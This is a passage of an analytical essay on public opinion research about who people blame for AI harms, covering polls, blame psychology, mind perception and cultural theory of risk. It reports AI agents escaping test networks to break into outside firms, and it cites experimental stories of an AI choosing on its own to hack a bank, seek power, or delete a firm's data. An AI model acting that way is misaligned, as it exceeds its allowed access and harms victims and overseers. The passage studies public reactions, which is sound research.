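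Ahmed could fairly reply that the experiment didn't expose participants to a summer of headlines about rogue AI, and that a slow effect wouldn't appear in a single session averaging 38 minutes. Participants were also judging mundane mishaps, such as wrong homework answers, in which the AI did roughly what someone had asked. YouGov's poll is a partial check, because it followed those headlines and YouGov's write-up refers to "rogue AI outbreaks". Even so, about 85% of respondents named a person or an organisation. If responsibility had dissipated, more of them might have said they didn't know. But YouGov has no earlier figure for comparison, and the missing option weakens the check further.

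### How the culprit changes with the harm

Companies can avoid responsibility without anyone treating an AI as a person. Ahmed also quotes Kate Crawford, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, who describes a "shell game" in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the end user can each point to another. The public doesn't settle on any one of them to blame.

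British respondents held the company most responsible after the testing incidents, but the Americans in Hou and colleagues' experiment held the user most responsible. The most likely reason is the kind of harm involved. In five of the six opening stories, the AI made a mistake. In one, a student copied a wrong answer, and in another, a city official passed on an inaccurate summary that led the city to spend money on the wrong repairs. In the sixth, someone deliberately misused the AI to generate false news for a campaign that misled many people.

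The misinformation story alone could account for the user's entire lead. If every participant put the user first in that story, the user's average across the other five would be about 1.95, and the developer's would be between 1.79 and 1.99. People might therefore hold the developer at least as responsible as the user for ordinary AI errors. The published averages combine all six stories, so they can't confirm this, but they also don't show that Americans generally blame users for what chatbots get wrong.

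When an AI system generates harmful political content, people can also blame the platform that distributes it. In March 2026, the American polling company Verasight asked 1,000 adults to rank four parties by their responsibility for such content. *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports that 12% ranked the platform first, about half the share that random ranking would produce. The title overstates this result, because another 32% ranked the platform second, putting it in the top two for nearly half the sample, and people who ranked it third or fourth may still think it behaved badly. The published result covers only the platform, so it is unclear whom the other 88% ranked first.

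| Harm | Who answered | Parties they could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI enters outside computers during testing | British public (YouGov) | AI company, its researchers or engineers, government, breached company | AI company first, 56% |
| Mostly AI errors that someone relied on | Americans recruited online (Hou and colleagues) | User, developer or deployer, AI itself | User first, average rank 1.79 of 3 |
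| Harmful political content made with AI | US adults (Verasight) | Platform and three others | Platform first for only 12% |

The pattern in the table may mean that people blame whoever was running the AI when the harm happened. The company was running its own tests, the student and the city official were running the chatbot, and a platform that hosts a fake video usually didn't make it. This would explain why an AI company comes first in one survey and shares second place in another, even if attitudes toward AI companies are the same in both. It is only a guess, because the surveys differ in country, wording and the parties respondents could choose. A proper test would give the same people the same list of parties, including the AI, and change only the story. The stories could include a cloned voice used in a scam, wrong advice about allergens, and an agent that breaks into a company on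 its own.

What people know about AI probably also affects whom they hold responsible. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 960 Americans about 24 situations involving an imaginary chatbot. When the researchers described an ordinary use of the chatbot and asked what could go wrong, 28% of the answers mentioned poor output and 27% mentioned made-up information. Participants rarely mentioned earlier faults, such as problems with how the developer had collected its data. People can see that a chatbot has invented a court case, but they need some knowledge of the industry to trace the error to a decision made in training. Those who lack that knowledge may blame only the lawyer who included the case in a filing without checking it.

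The sample was unusual in that 93% of participants used generative AI, and most situations asked them to imagine being Waso's user. Li and colleagues note that this may have discouraged them from seeing users as a source of harm.

The same survey asked who should address the harms of generative AI, and the answers were broader than any in the table. Many participants named the government and industry, but also users and the public. Like the Delphi panel's ratings, these answers concern duties rather than blame, and earlier research that Li and colleagues cite shows that people can assign the two very differently. Lima and colleagues found that people overwhelmingly blamed developers or users when an algorithm caused harm. But David and colleagues found that American adults assigned significantly more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations.

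## Why blame goes to people: intention, control and distrust of companies

When AI systems broke into outside computers during testing, most Britons in YouGov's poll held the AI company responsible. One explanation, from moral psychology, is that people look for somebody who could have prevented the harm, and a company fits that description better than a program does. Another is that many people already distrusted AI companies and would have blamed them whatever the details. A company that wants to avoid blame can seal its test networks and prove that it did so. That should help if people are judging what the company could have prevented, but it may not help much if they had already made up their minds.

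### From a broken norm to someone to blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes blame as the result of a series of judgements. An observer notices that an event has broken a norm and works out whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, she may feel angry or sad, but she has no one to blame. If somebody did, she judges whether they did it on purpose.

If an act was intentional, an observer considers the person's reasons, which can excuse it (self-defence) or make it worse (stealing to buy drugs). If it was unintentional, the observer considers whether the person should have prevented the harm and whether they could have. The psychologists call these obligation and capacity, and capacity includes being able to foresee the harm. The observer will blame the person for an accident only if they believe or assume that the person had both. People don't always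 work through every step. When they hear about a school shooting, for example, they settle most of these questions at once.

In the earlier example, an agent escapes its practice network and breaks into another firm. The company caused this by building the agent and starting the test, but nobody there intended the break-in, so the judgement follows the unintentional branch. Obligation is easy to establish because the company chose to run the test. The company could argue, however, that it lacked the capacity to prevent the break-in. Blame should drop sharply if the engineers had sealed the network and the agent escaped through a flaw that no one knew about, but it should rise if one of them had warned the managers a week earlier.

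If an executive is warned that an AI agent is risky and releases it anyway to beat a rival, people will probably say she caused any resulting harm knowingly. They would probably call the harm intentional only if a questionnaire offered no better word. Malle and colleagues discuss an experiment by Joshua Knobe in which a chief executive approves a profitable plan that he knows will harm the environment and says he doesn't care about the harm. About 80% of participants said he had harmed the environment intentionally. But when Guglielmo and Malle let people pick the most accurate description, 1% chose "intentionally" and 86% chose "knowingly".

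The agent itself is a harder case because it caused the break-in more directly than anyone, but causing harm isn't enough for blame. Malle and colleagues think people blame only those who can understand norms, remember them and use them to control their own behaviour. People who doubt the agent can do this will treat it like a faulty brake and keep looking for a person to blame. If they think it can, they will treat the break-in as intentional, and the agent will look bad because it picked its own target and "I was finishing my task" is a poor excuse. On this theory, people could well blame an AI if they saw enough of a mind in it.

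*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on AI accidents with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about cause, obligation and capacity for the victim, the AI's user and the deployer, then divided the fault among them. When the answers implied that one party deserved more blame than another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of cases, compared with 58% expected by chance. But when participants gave identical answers for two parties, the parties' shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. Obligation and capacity predict fairly well who gets more blame but are much worse at predicting how much, which leaves room for other influences, such as distrust.

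### How much of a mind people see in AI

Mind perception is how far people credit a thing with the ability to plan and act, or to feel. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a chimpanzee, God and a robot called Kismet. The 18 mental capacities they rated fell into two groups. Agency included planning, self-control and thought, while experience included hunger, fear and pleasure. Respondents also judged which of two characters would more deserve punishment for causing a death. Across the characters, deserving punishment correlated with agency at 0.82 and with experience at only 0.22. If people judge AI by the same standard, they should blame a system that seems able to plan even if they don't think it has feelings.

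Americans see rather little agency in today's AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 adults conducted for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. Only 22% agreed that generative AI, such as ChatGPT, can make the right decisions without human supervision, and 20% agreed that it can tell right from wrong. More respondents agreed (42%) than disagreed (33%) that it can only do what humans tell it to do.

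Yet 65% also agreed that generative AI "should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions", and only 11% disagreed. This fits poorly with the view that people spare AI because they see no mind in it. The wording explains some of the agreement, because the statement presupposed that AI makes decisions and didn't mention a company that respondents might have preferred to hold responsible. Some may have meant only that somebody should answer for what AI does.

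When people have to divide up responsibility, they usually assign little to AI. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide 100% of the responsibility for incidents based on real ones, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. On average, participants gave the programmer 40%, the company 35%, the government 17% and the AI 8%. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

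Joo then ran an experiment that tried to change how much mind people saw in an AI. The 101 participants read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. Half were told that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar. They assigned Tony 10% of the responsibility, compared with 6% for the nameless version, and the company's share fell from 29% to 23%. These differences are only suggestive, because both passed the usual statistical threshold only under a one-tailed test, which checks for a change in a single direction.

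The format may also have reduced the company's share of the blame, because when shares must add up to 100, a larger share for the AI leaves less for everyone else. People can apparently blame an AI more without blaming its maker less. In another of Joo's experiments, 163 people rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7. Giving the AI a name, a dog and a favourite film raised its rating from 2.36 to 3.03. The company's rating also rose, from 5.63 to 6.04, though that rise could be due to chance.

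The link with mind perception was much weaker among Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors. About 36% assigned the AI some fault in at least one of the two cases they judged, but the AI's share of the fault correlated only weakly with perceived agency (0.12) and perceived experience (0.11), and both correlations could be due to chance. This doesn't contradict Joo outright, because Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems participants use every day, while Joo asked about the one in the story. Someone can think ChatGPT is mindless and still blame an agent that deletes a firm's data without checking with anyone, as one juror did in giving it 65% of the fault.

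People also have a practical reason not to blame an AI system, since no court can fine or jail it and it has no money to compensate a victim. Malle and colleagues see blame as a way for a community to regulate its members' behaviour, so blaming something that can't feel ashamed or change its ways seems pointless. Joo draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that an AI could be a convenient target because an unfair accusation can't hurt it, whereas wrongly accusing a person does harm. Joo's point probably applies better to someone grumbling about a chatbot at home than to someone who has to decide who pays.

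### When the AI picks the crime

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closer than the YouGov poll or the ranking experiment to showing how people divide blame between a company and its AI when no one told the AI to do harm. In its experiments, British and American participants read about the hacking of hundreds of bank accounts. They rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less.

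| What happened in the story | Average blame for the AI | Average blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack the bank, and it does | 47 | 87 |
| User asks the AI for money, and it decides to hack the bank | 74 | 50 |
| AI decides by itself to seek power and hacks the bank | 73 | 49 |
| AI tells the user to hack the bank, and he does | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks the user for money, and he decides to hack the bank | 26 | 94 |

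In the first row, which is misuse, participants blamed the person. In the second and third, which are misalignment, they blamed the AI more than its user. But they blamed an AI that decided to rob the bank after a vague request less than they blamed a human who did the same (74 versus 94).

Carro and Lagnado then added the developer to the second story. The developer had skipped the security tests that might have revealed the problem, and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Participants saw the developer and the AI as about equally important causes of the theft. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged.

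This is the best evidence against the simple claim that people blame controllers instead of AI systems. At least in this story, people blamed the AI heavily and also held its developer to account. But the evidence is limited. Fewer than 90 people read each version, and the wording strongly suggested that the AI was a culprit, saying it "took the initiative" and reached its decision "autonomously". A newspaper report that began with the company's failure to run tests might have produced lower ratings for the AI.

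People will probably blame AI systems more as agents do more without instructions. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai et al., 2023) cites an experiment in which people gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when its autonomy had no direct effect on the task. Eom and colleagues conducted their interviews months before the break-ins of summer 2026, so Americans may already see more agency in AI than those figures suggest.

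But the AI's share of blame may only grow so far. In the table, it jumps when the AI chooses the method and stays flat when the AI chooses the goal as well. Joo's first study allows a rough estimate of how much the share could grow. Each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale went with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3.0 fewer for the company. If the average rating rose from about 2.2 to 5 and the relationship held, the AI's share would go from 8% to 19% and the company's from 35% to 26%. The programmer's share showed no clear change, so the company and the programmer would still have about two-thirds of the responsibility between them.

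The change could also be uneven across countries. *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,000 people about AI doctors, judges and other workers. People's fears depended on the gap between the traits they thought a job required and those they thought AI could have, and countries differed on both. Countries may differ as much on whether an AI can be at fault.

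### The nearest human

Even if blame goes to people, it may go to the wrong ones. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) explains the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which refers to a human operator who takes a disproportionate share of the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. When an operator absorbs the blame, the manufacturer may benefit.

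Most of the evidence comes from studies of cars. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2020) examined cases in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When one of them caused the death by intervening unnecessarily, people blamed whichever had intervened. When both wrongly failed to intervene, people consistently blamed the machine less than the human. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) reports that people blame drivers even when the automation failed and they had to take over at once, with no reasonable chance of avoiding the crash.

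That last result is a problem for the path model, which predicts that people won't blame a driver who couldn't have prevented the crash. The most likely explanation is that people overestimate what a driver can do in a second or two. The model describes how people use their beliefs about capacity, and those beliefs can be wrong. People might similarly blame a night-shift technician watching 50 AI agents for a failure the technician couldn't have prevented.

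*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared automated cars with human drivers and found that people blamed the automated cars more, however difficult the situation. This seems to conflict with the shared-control experiments. The two results are compatible if people judge a machine harshly when it drives alone but shift blame to the human when there is one beside it. Most AI agents have a human nearby, so the shared-control experiments are probably the better guide.

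Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reassign an AI's blame when the law doesn't allow the AI to be held at fault. They asked mock jurors to divide fault among four parties, then told them that an AI isn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had given the AI some fault, jurors moved at least part of that fault to the user or the victim rather than to the deployer.

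Three participants started with the same split for a leaked manuscript: 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. One moved the AI's 15% to the deployer. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, which gave the deployer 47%. The third raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45%, which left the deployer with 30%, down from 40%.

Most of the 71 cases are proportional increases in blame, which can hardly be called scapegoating. But in 27% of judgements, the user or victim gained more blame than proportion would explain. An AI's blame doesn't automatically pass to the company that deployed it, which matters when interpreting a poll that offers no option to blame the AI.

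Using software can also help a company when discrimination occurs. Bigman and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, found that people felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and were less likely to find the company legally liable. The paper reports eight studies and attributes the difference to motive, because people don't think a machine is prejudiced. Participants were more outraged when they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexism had written the algorithm. An AI company may therefore be able to defend itself by saying that nobody intended the harm, but that defence could fail if a leaked email shows that someone there didn't care about it.

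### Distrust that came before the accident

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Some 45% had no trust at all, while 3% had a lot.

That poll followed the summer's break-ins, which could have caused some of the distrust. A CBS News poll of 2,064 adults in May is better evidence of what people thought beforehand. In that poll, 78% thought AI companies wanted to replace human workers. The same share thought the companies were seeking more power, including 83% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 75% of Republicans.

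But 71% also thought the companies wanted to make scientific and medical advances, and 68% thought they wanted to make tasks easier. At least 49% must have said yes to both power and science (78 + 71 − 100). Many Americans evidently see AI companies as ambitious and self-interested without dismissing everything they do as worthless.

In July 2026 Navigator Research, a progressive polling organisation, surveyed congressional districts that either party might win. *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that 65% agreed that AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite who profit off of harmful, addictive products" and use the money to manipulate politics, while 22% preferred a more positive statement.

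The wording is loaded because it combines corruption, addiction, political manipulation and greed, so a respondent who accepted only one of these charges had to accept the others too or side with the executives. In the same survey, 65% viewed AI companies unfavourably and 23% favourably, almost exactly the same split as on the "corrupt elite" statement. That statement may therefore have measured little more than general dislike of the companies. These districts also don't represent the whole country.

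Some distrust of companies has nothing to do with AI. In one of Navigator's focus groups, participants complained that billionaires such as Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos didn't pay enough tax. Distrust may also come from broader values, such as a dislike of inequality. This distrust gives people a reason to suspect a company before they know what went wrong.

*Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) describes how suspicion could turn into blame. In Alicke's model, people immediately sense who is good or bad in a harmful event, then review the evidence in a way that favours blaming the person they dislike. Unlike in the path model, they have partly reached a verdict before they consider the evidence. For example, a man who loathes an AI company may decide that it "must have known" about a flaw because he wants it to be guilty.

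### How to tell the two explanations apart

Even if people blame disliked companies more, they aren't necessarily biased, because a bad reputation can be evidence. If a company has cut corners before, it is reasonable to suspect that it did so again. Alicke and Zell found that people blamed a dislikable man more than a likeable one for accidentally punching a woman. Malle and colleagues reply that the dislikable man had been rude to a policeman, mean to a friend and drinking beer earlier that day, so participants might fairly have thought he was more careless in the fight too.

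They suggest looking at which judgements change. Suppose people read about the same break-in at a company they dislike and at a university they admire. If reputation works as evidence, it should affect their guesses about things the story leaves open, such as whether anyone ignored a warning, but not their judgement of how directly the test caused the break-in. A desire to blame would push every answer in the same direction.

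A second version would tell participants what precautions were taken. Half would learn that outside inspectors had approved the sealed network, and half that the managers had skipped the inspection to save a week. If the path model is right, this difference should strongly affect blame, and the organisation's name should matter little once the facts are clear. If distrust drives the blame, participants should blame the disliked company more than the university even when both had taken every precaution.

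In one of Carro and Lagnado's stories, the developer ignored test results that showed the danger, and in another it never ran the tests. Participants held it similarly blameworthy in both. They might have blamed the developer whatever it did, but we can't tell from this experiment, because both developers failed in an obvious duty and there was no careful one for comparison.

Studies outside AI give the path model somewhat more support. In four experiments, Monroe and Malle gave people new information after they had made a first judgement. People who wanted to blame someone would have raised blame more readily than they lowered it, but participants adjusted about equally in both directions. In a study by Janice Nadler, an agent's bad character raised blame when each participant read about one person, but the effect disappeared when participants compared a good and a bad character who had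 done the same thing. However, none of these participants were judging an industry that three-quarters of the public distrusts, and they might not be as willing to change their minds about one.

Juries are a closer comparison. Valerie Hans, whose research Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. She found no support for the simple idea that jurors find against corporations because corporations have more money. The higher standard fits the path model's idea of obligation, since an organisation with experts and lawyers should be able to anticipate more than a private citizen.

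Distrust also extends more widely than blame. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately. If distrust were enough to attract blame, governments would probably get much of the blame for AI accidents. Yet Joo's participants gave the government less than half as much responsibility as either the programmer or the company, and only 8% of Britons in the YouGov poll put it first. The comparison is loose because the samples and countries differ, but it suggests that people pay attention to who was running the system.

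Most plausibly, control and obligation determine which party people consider blaming, while distrust makes them quicker to believe that it was negligent. The balance may depend on the setting. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later account of the path model, argues that communities expect people to justify their accusations with evidence. Distrust of AI companies could therefore easily count for more in an online poll, where respondents don't have to defend their answers, than in court, where a juror has to defend a verdict to eleven others.

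## How cultural values shape which AI dangers people see

People differ in whom they distrust with AI. A woman who thinks big corporations usually get away with wrongdoing may suspect an AI company, while her neighbour, who thinks the same of the government, may suspect a ministry. Cultural theory, developed by the British anthropologist Mary Douglas, tries to explain such differences by proposing that social groups pick out dangers and culprits in ways that defend their way of life. If that holds for AI, people who say they worry more about humans than about AI agents may have very different humans in mind.

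### Why unpopular people attract blame

Douglas (1992), in *Risk and Blame*, compares how communities might explain a woman's death. In one, people say she broke a taboo, so they hold purification rites and urge everyone to obey the rules. In another, they say a rival had stronger magic, and her family wants compensation or revenge. In a third, they say an enemy of the community killed her, possibly a traitor among them, and they set out to find and punish the culprit. Each community has its own stock of explanations, and each explanation leads to a particular response. Douglas argues that after a disaster, people generally blame someone who was already unpopular.

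The danger can be real. *Cultural theory and risk* (Tansey and O'Riordan, 1999) gives the example of fourteenth-century Europe, where bad water was a constant hazard but became a political issue only when people who were persecuting Jews accused them of poisoning the wells. With AI accidents, the choice of culprit can be subtler, because the developer and the regulator may both have failed.

Douglas long accepted that science had made modern societies different by letting people trace misfortunes to their real causes. She later changed her mind, and with the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky she applied her theory to the United States in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They wanted to know why Americans felt more at risk even though they were living longer. Tansey and O'Riordan explain that part of the answer was that the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal had weakened faith in the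 country's main institutions, while new environmental groups had formed on the edges of politics. These groups were voluntary, with no ranks and little hold over their members, so a shared outside danger, such as a polluting industry, helped to keep them together. This explanation doesn't imply that the groups were wrong about the pollution.

### Four ways of life

Cultural theorists sort ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how far people see themselves as part of a collective, and "grid" is how far rules and rank limit what each person may do. Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues (2024) describe the four combinations in *Navigating the Cultural Maze*. Hierarchists are high on both dimensions. They value order and think everyone has a proper place. Egalitarians belong to strong groups with few ranks and want everyone to have an equal say. Individualists, who are low on both dimensions,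 value free choice and accept the differences in power that come with it. Fatalists live under strict rules without feeling part of a group, and think forces beyond human control decide what happens.

People with different ways of life tend to blame different culprits for danger. The American law professor Dan Kahan gives the standard example of environmental risk in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. Egalitarians readily believe that industry is dangerous because they already see it as a source of inequality. Individualists resist the idea because accepting it would invite restrictions on business. Hierarchists also resist it because they take it as an accusation that the people in charge are incompetent, but they may worry a great deal about people who break social norms. Fatalists see little point in trying to reduce any risk.

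### Kahan's two scales

Kahan and his colleagues turned this into a psychological theory called cultural cognition, in which people fit their beliefs about risk to the values of their group. Earlier researchers had used a separate scale for each way of life, and some respondents scored high as both hierarchists and egalitarians, a combination for which cultural theory makes no clear prediction. Kahan's team instead uses two scales that together give each person a single position.

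One scale runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism. People who agree that "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" score closer to hierarchy, while those who think a more equal distribution of wealth would improve society score closer to egalitarianism. The other scale runs from individualism to communitarianism, which is Kahan's name for the strong-group outlook. An individualist agrees that "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives", and a communitarian agrees that society has a duty to meet everyone's basic needs.

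Some of these items are poorly suited to explaining attitudes to AI law. One individualist item is the statement that government regulations are almost always a waste of time and money. If people who agree with it also oppose regulating AI, the scale does little to explain why, because it has measured a more general form of the same opinion.

Kahan's map also leaves out fatalists. It fills the corner for strict ranks and weak group ties with "hierarchical individualists", such as a rancher who resents outside interference but expects obedience from his family and ranch hands. Kahan admits he has never understood how fatalism could be a group's outlook. The omission is a problem when applying the map to AI, because some people may well think that nobody can control the technology, whoever is in charge.

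Other cultural theorists, including Steve Rayner, have argued that outlooks belong to institutions and that people change outlooks as they move between them. On that view, an engineer could see a misbehaving AI as a technical fault at the office and as a corporate scandal at a union meeting that evening. Kahan doubts this but knows of no one who has run the experiment that would settle it, moving people at random from one institution to another.

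### How values could change beliefs about risk

Kahan's group has studied several ways that values might affect factual beliefs. One is identity-protective cognition, the tendency to adopt the beliefs of one's own group because people who disagree can lose friends or status. In a survey of 1,800 Americans, white men rated environmental risks lower than women and minorities did, and white men with hierarchical outlooks accounted for the difference. Kahan argues that these men gain status from positions in industry and government, so they have the most to lose if people decide that industry is harmful. That is plausible, but a survey can't show what motivated them.

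Biased assimilation is the habit of accepting evidence that suits one's outlook and finding fault with the rest. As a result, two people who disagree can read the same balanced article and disagree even more afterward.

People also tend to trust experts who seem to share their values. Kahan's group tested this with 1,500 Americans and a vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Some participants read opposing arguments from invented professors, whose photographs and book titles hinted at their values. When the professors took the positions their apparent values would suggest, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians disagreed more about whether the vaccine was safe. When the professors swapped positions, the gap narrowed, and individualists and communitarians even switched which group thought the vaccine was less safe.

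The hints about the professors' values were obvious, since one had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood*. Most people would find it harder to guess an AI researcher's values, so the effect could be smaller in arguments about AI.

### The nanotechnology experiment

Kahan and four colleagues studied biased assimilation in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008). Nanotechnology, the making and manipulating of materials on the scale of atoms and molecules, was a good test case because about 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. The few who knew about it mostly liked it, and some commentators expected everyone else to like it too as they learned more.

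In the experiment, some of the 1,850 participants received no information, while others read the same balanced information about the technology's risks and benefits. Kahan reports that without the information, 61% of hierarchical individualists and 61% of egalitarian communitarians thought the benefits outweighed the risks. With it, 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians thought so, a gap of 63 percentage points.

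These percentages are a statistical model's estimates of how people with each outlook would answer, not counts of participants. People near the middle of the scales presumably moved less. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that a poll taken before people know much about a technology can miss a division that appears later.

The researchers also explained why people who already knew about nanotechnology liked it. They were more likely to be hierarchical individualists, and they also saw relatively little danger in nuclear power, private guns and mad cow disease. Learning about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have made them less worried about mad cow disease, so they had probably taken an interest in nanotechnology because they were already comfortable with risky technology in general.

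People who use AI every day seem to worry about it nearly as much as adults in general. In the Rutgers survey of summer 2026, 48% of daily users were worried, compared with half of all adults.

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) describes people with egalitarian or communitarian values as predisposed to blame commerce and industry for inequality and environmental harm. That is close to the claim that publics blame the people who control AI, but the experiment compared participants' beliefs about risks and benefits and did not measure whom they blamed.

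### What the theory predicts for AI

Douglas and Wildavsky wrote about pollution and nuclear power. The table below extends their theory to AI, so its entries are predictions, not findings.

| Way of life | Predicted culprit | Predicted remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | Criminals, hostile states and careless amateurs | Licences, official experts and stronger policing |
| Egalitarian | Large AI companies and their wealthy owners | Higher taxes, public control and a say for workers |
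| Individualist | Governments that use AI to watch or direct people | Competition, private lawsuits and limits on state power |
| Fatalist | Nobody in particular, or everyone in charge | None that would work |

In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI than about autonomous agents, but they may not agree on which humans to worry about. A hierarchist might have a foreign hacker in mind, an egalitarian a billionaire, and an individualist a police department with facial recognition.

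People with different cultural values could disagree about misalignment too. If an AI agent ignored its instructions and broke into a bank, an egalitarian would probably say that a greedy company had skipped its safety tests. A hierarchist might be more troubled by the disobedience and want stricter supervision. An individualist could blame a faulty product, think the bank should sue, and suspect that politicians would use the break-in as an excuse to take control of the industry.

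The individualist row fits poorly with the idea that people who fear AI's controllers will support regulation, because regulators are controllers too. Individualists can stop buying from a company but can't opt out of a government, so they may well fear the government more. They could see a law that gives officials power over AI models as the same danger it is supposed to prevent. But individualists also have reasons to dislike a company that has no competitors or helps the state spy on people. The theory doesn't settle which fear would be stronger.

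This flexibility is a weakness because, after an AI accident, a supporter of the theory could probably find a cultural reason for almost any pattern of blame. The predictions are much more useful if researchers write them down before they collect the answers.

### Values and attitudes to AI in surveys

The most direct attempt to apply these ideas to AI is *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022). It draws on surveys of 3,524 American adults in May 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and of 425 people finishing a master's-level AI course at Georgia Tech that spring. Most of the 425 worked in technology, but only about 12% worked directly on AI.

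The researchers adapted Kahan's items to measure individualism and egalitarianism. They also measured risk aversion (a general dislike of taking risks in everyday life) and techno-scepticism (unease about new technology and the motives behind it). They compared two statistical models of the public's answers. Both included characteristics such as age, income and political orientation, but only one allowed the four values to affect attitudes to AI directly. The table shows the share of the variation in answers that each model explained.

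| Attitude | Without the four values | With the four values |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 13% | 27% |
| AI will benefit society | 11% | 26% |
| People should use AI | 46% | 47% |
| AI needs careful management | 9% | 24% |
| The government should regulate AI | 8% | 20% |

The values more than doubled the explained variation for every attitude except support for using AI. The exception arises partly because both models include people's beliefs about AI's benefits, which predict support for its use so well that the values add little. The researchers also advise some caution about the figures for that attitude, because the model fitted the question oddly.

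Four-fifths of the variation in support for government regulation remains unexplained. A forecaster who knew everything in the fuller model would reduce the typical error in guessing a person's answer by about 11%, since

1 − √(1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.11

Without the four values, the reduction would be about 4%. Values are therefore useful for describing large groups but poor at predicting what any one person thinks about AI law.

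Not all of the improvement supports Douglas or Kahan, either. Risk aversion and techno-scepticism aren't ways of life in their theories. The techno-scepticism scale includes the statement "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies", and people who agree with that are likely to be less keen on AI than others. Another item, that new technologies are more about profit than improving people's lives, comes closer to measuring suspicion of the people behind the technology, but the published comparison doesn't separate its effect from the rest.

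The directions of the effects are a bigger problem for the theory. Individualists supported AI more, as expected, and techno-sceptics supported it less. But egalitarianism and risk aversion, which usually go with doubts about new technology, also predicted more support. Among the public, egalitarianism even predicted more support for AI-based weapons, although it predicted less among the technology workers. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated decisions to be fairer than human ones. That was a reasonable expectation in 2021 for someone who hadn't read about biased algorithms, but egalitarians may no longer hold it.

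The wording of the questionnaire could also have contributed. Kahan's balanced scales worked badly in the pilot surveys, so the researchers kept only statements that expressed individualism or egalitarianism and dropped those that expressed the opposite. People who tend to agree with whatever they read would therefore score high on both values, and might also agree that society should use AI. This can't be the whole explanation, because the techno-scepticism scale was also one-sided, yet it predicted less support. Removing inattentive respondents also made little difference to most results. But a survey with balanced scales would be needed to rule out this effect.

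Technology workers supported using AI more than the public did, by 1.17 points on a five-point scale. Differences in values may explain part of this gap, since the workers were less individualistic and less sceptical of technology, each by about half a standard deviation. Support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points between the two groups, so the workers' enthusiasm for AI evidently didn't make them hostile to regulating it.

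Other research on AI fits cultural theory less well than it first appears to. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The largest group (43%) was concerned but pragmatic, and another 29% were extremely alarmed. People who were more concerned about AI also rated dangers in their own communities, such as speeding and drunk driving, as more serious. Rafe and colleagues take this as evidence that worldviews organise people's fears.

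A simpler explanation is that some people worry more than others. Cultural theory predicts that each group will exaggerate some dangers and overlook others, but here, as in the Clearer Thinking ratings, the same people tended to rate everything as worse. Rafe and colleagues also predicted group membership from political ideology and party rather than from a measure of worldview.

### Outside the United States

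Kahan developed the two scales with American participants and suspects that directly translated versions would work badly elsewhere. Borozdina and colleagues found this kind of problem when they gave a different set of 12 statements, three for each way of life, to 558 people in Arkansas and 1,374 in Seoul. In Seoul, answers to the hierarchist statements weren't consistent with one another, so it is unclear what a high score there would mean. Worldviews also predicted political ideology and environmental concern more strongly in Arkansas than in Seoul.

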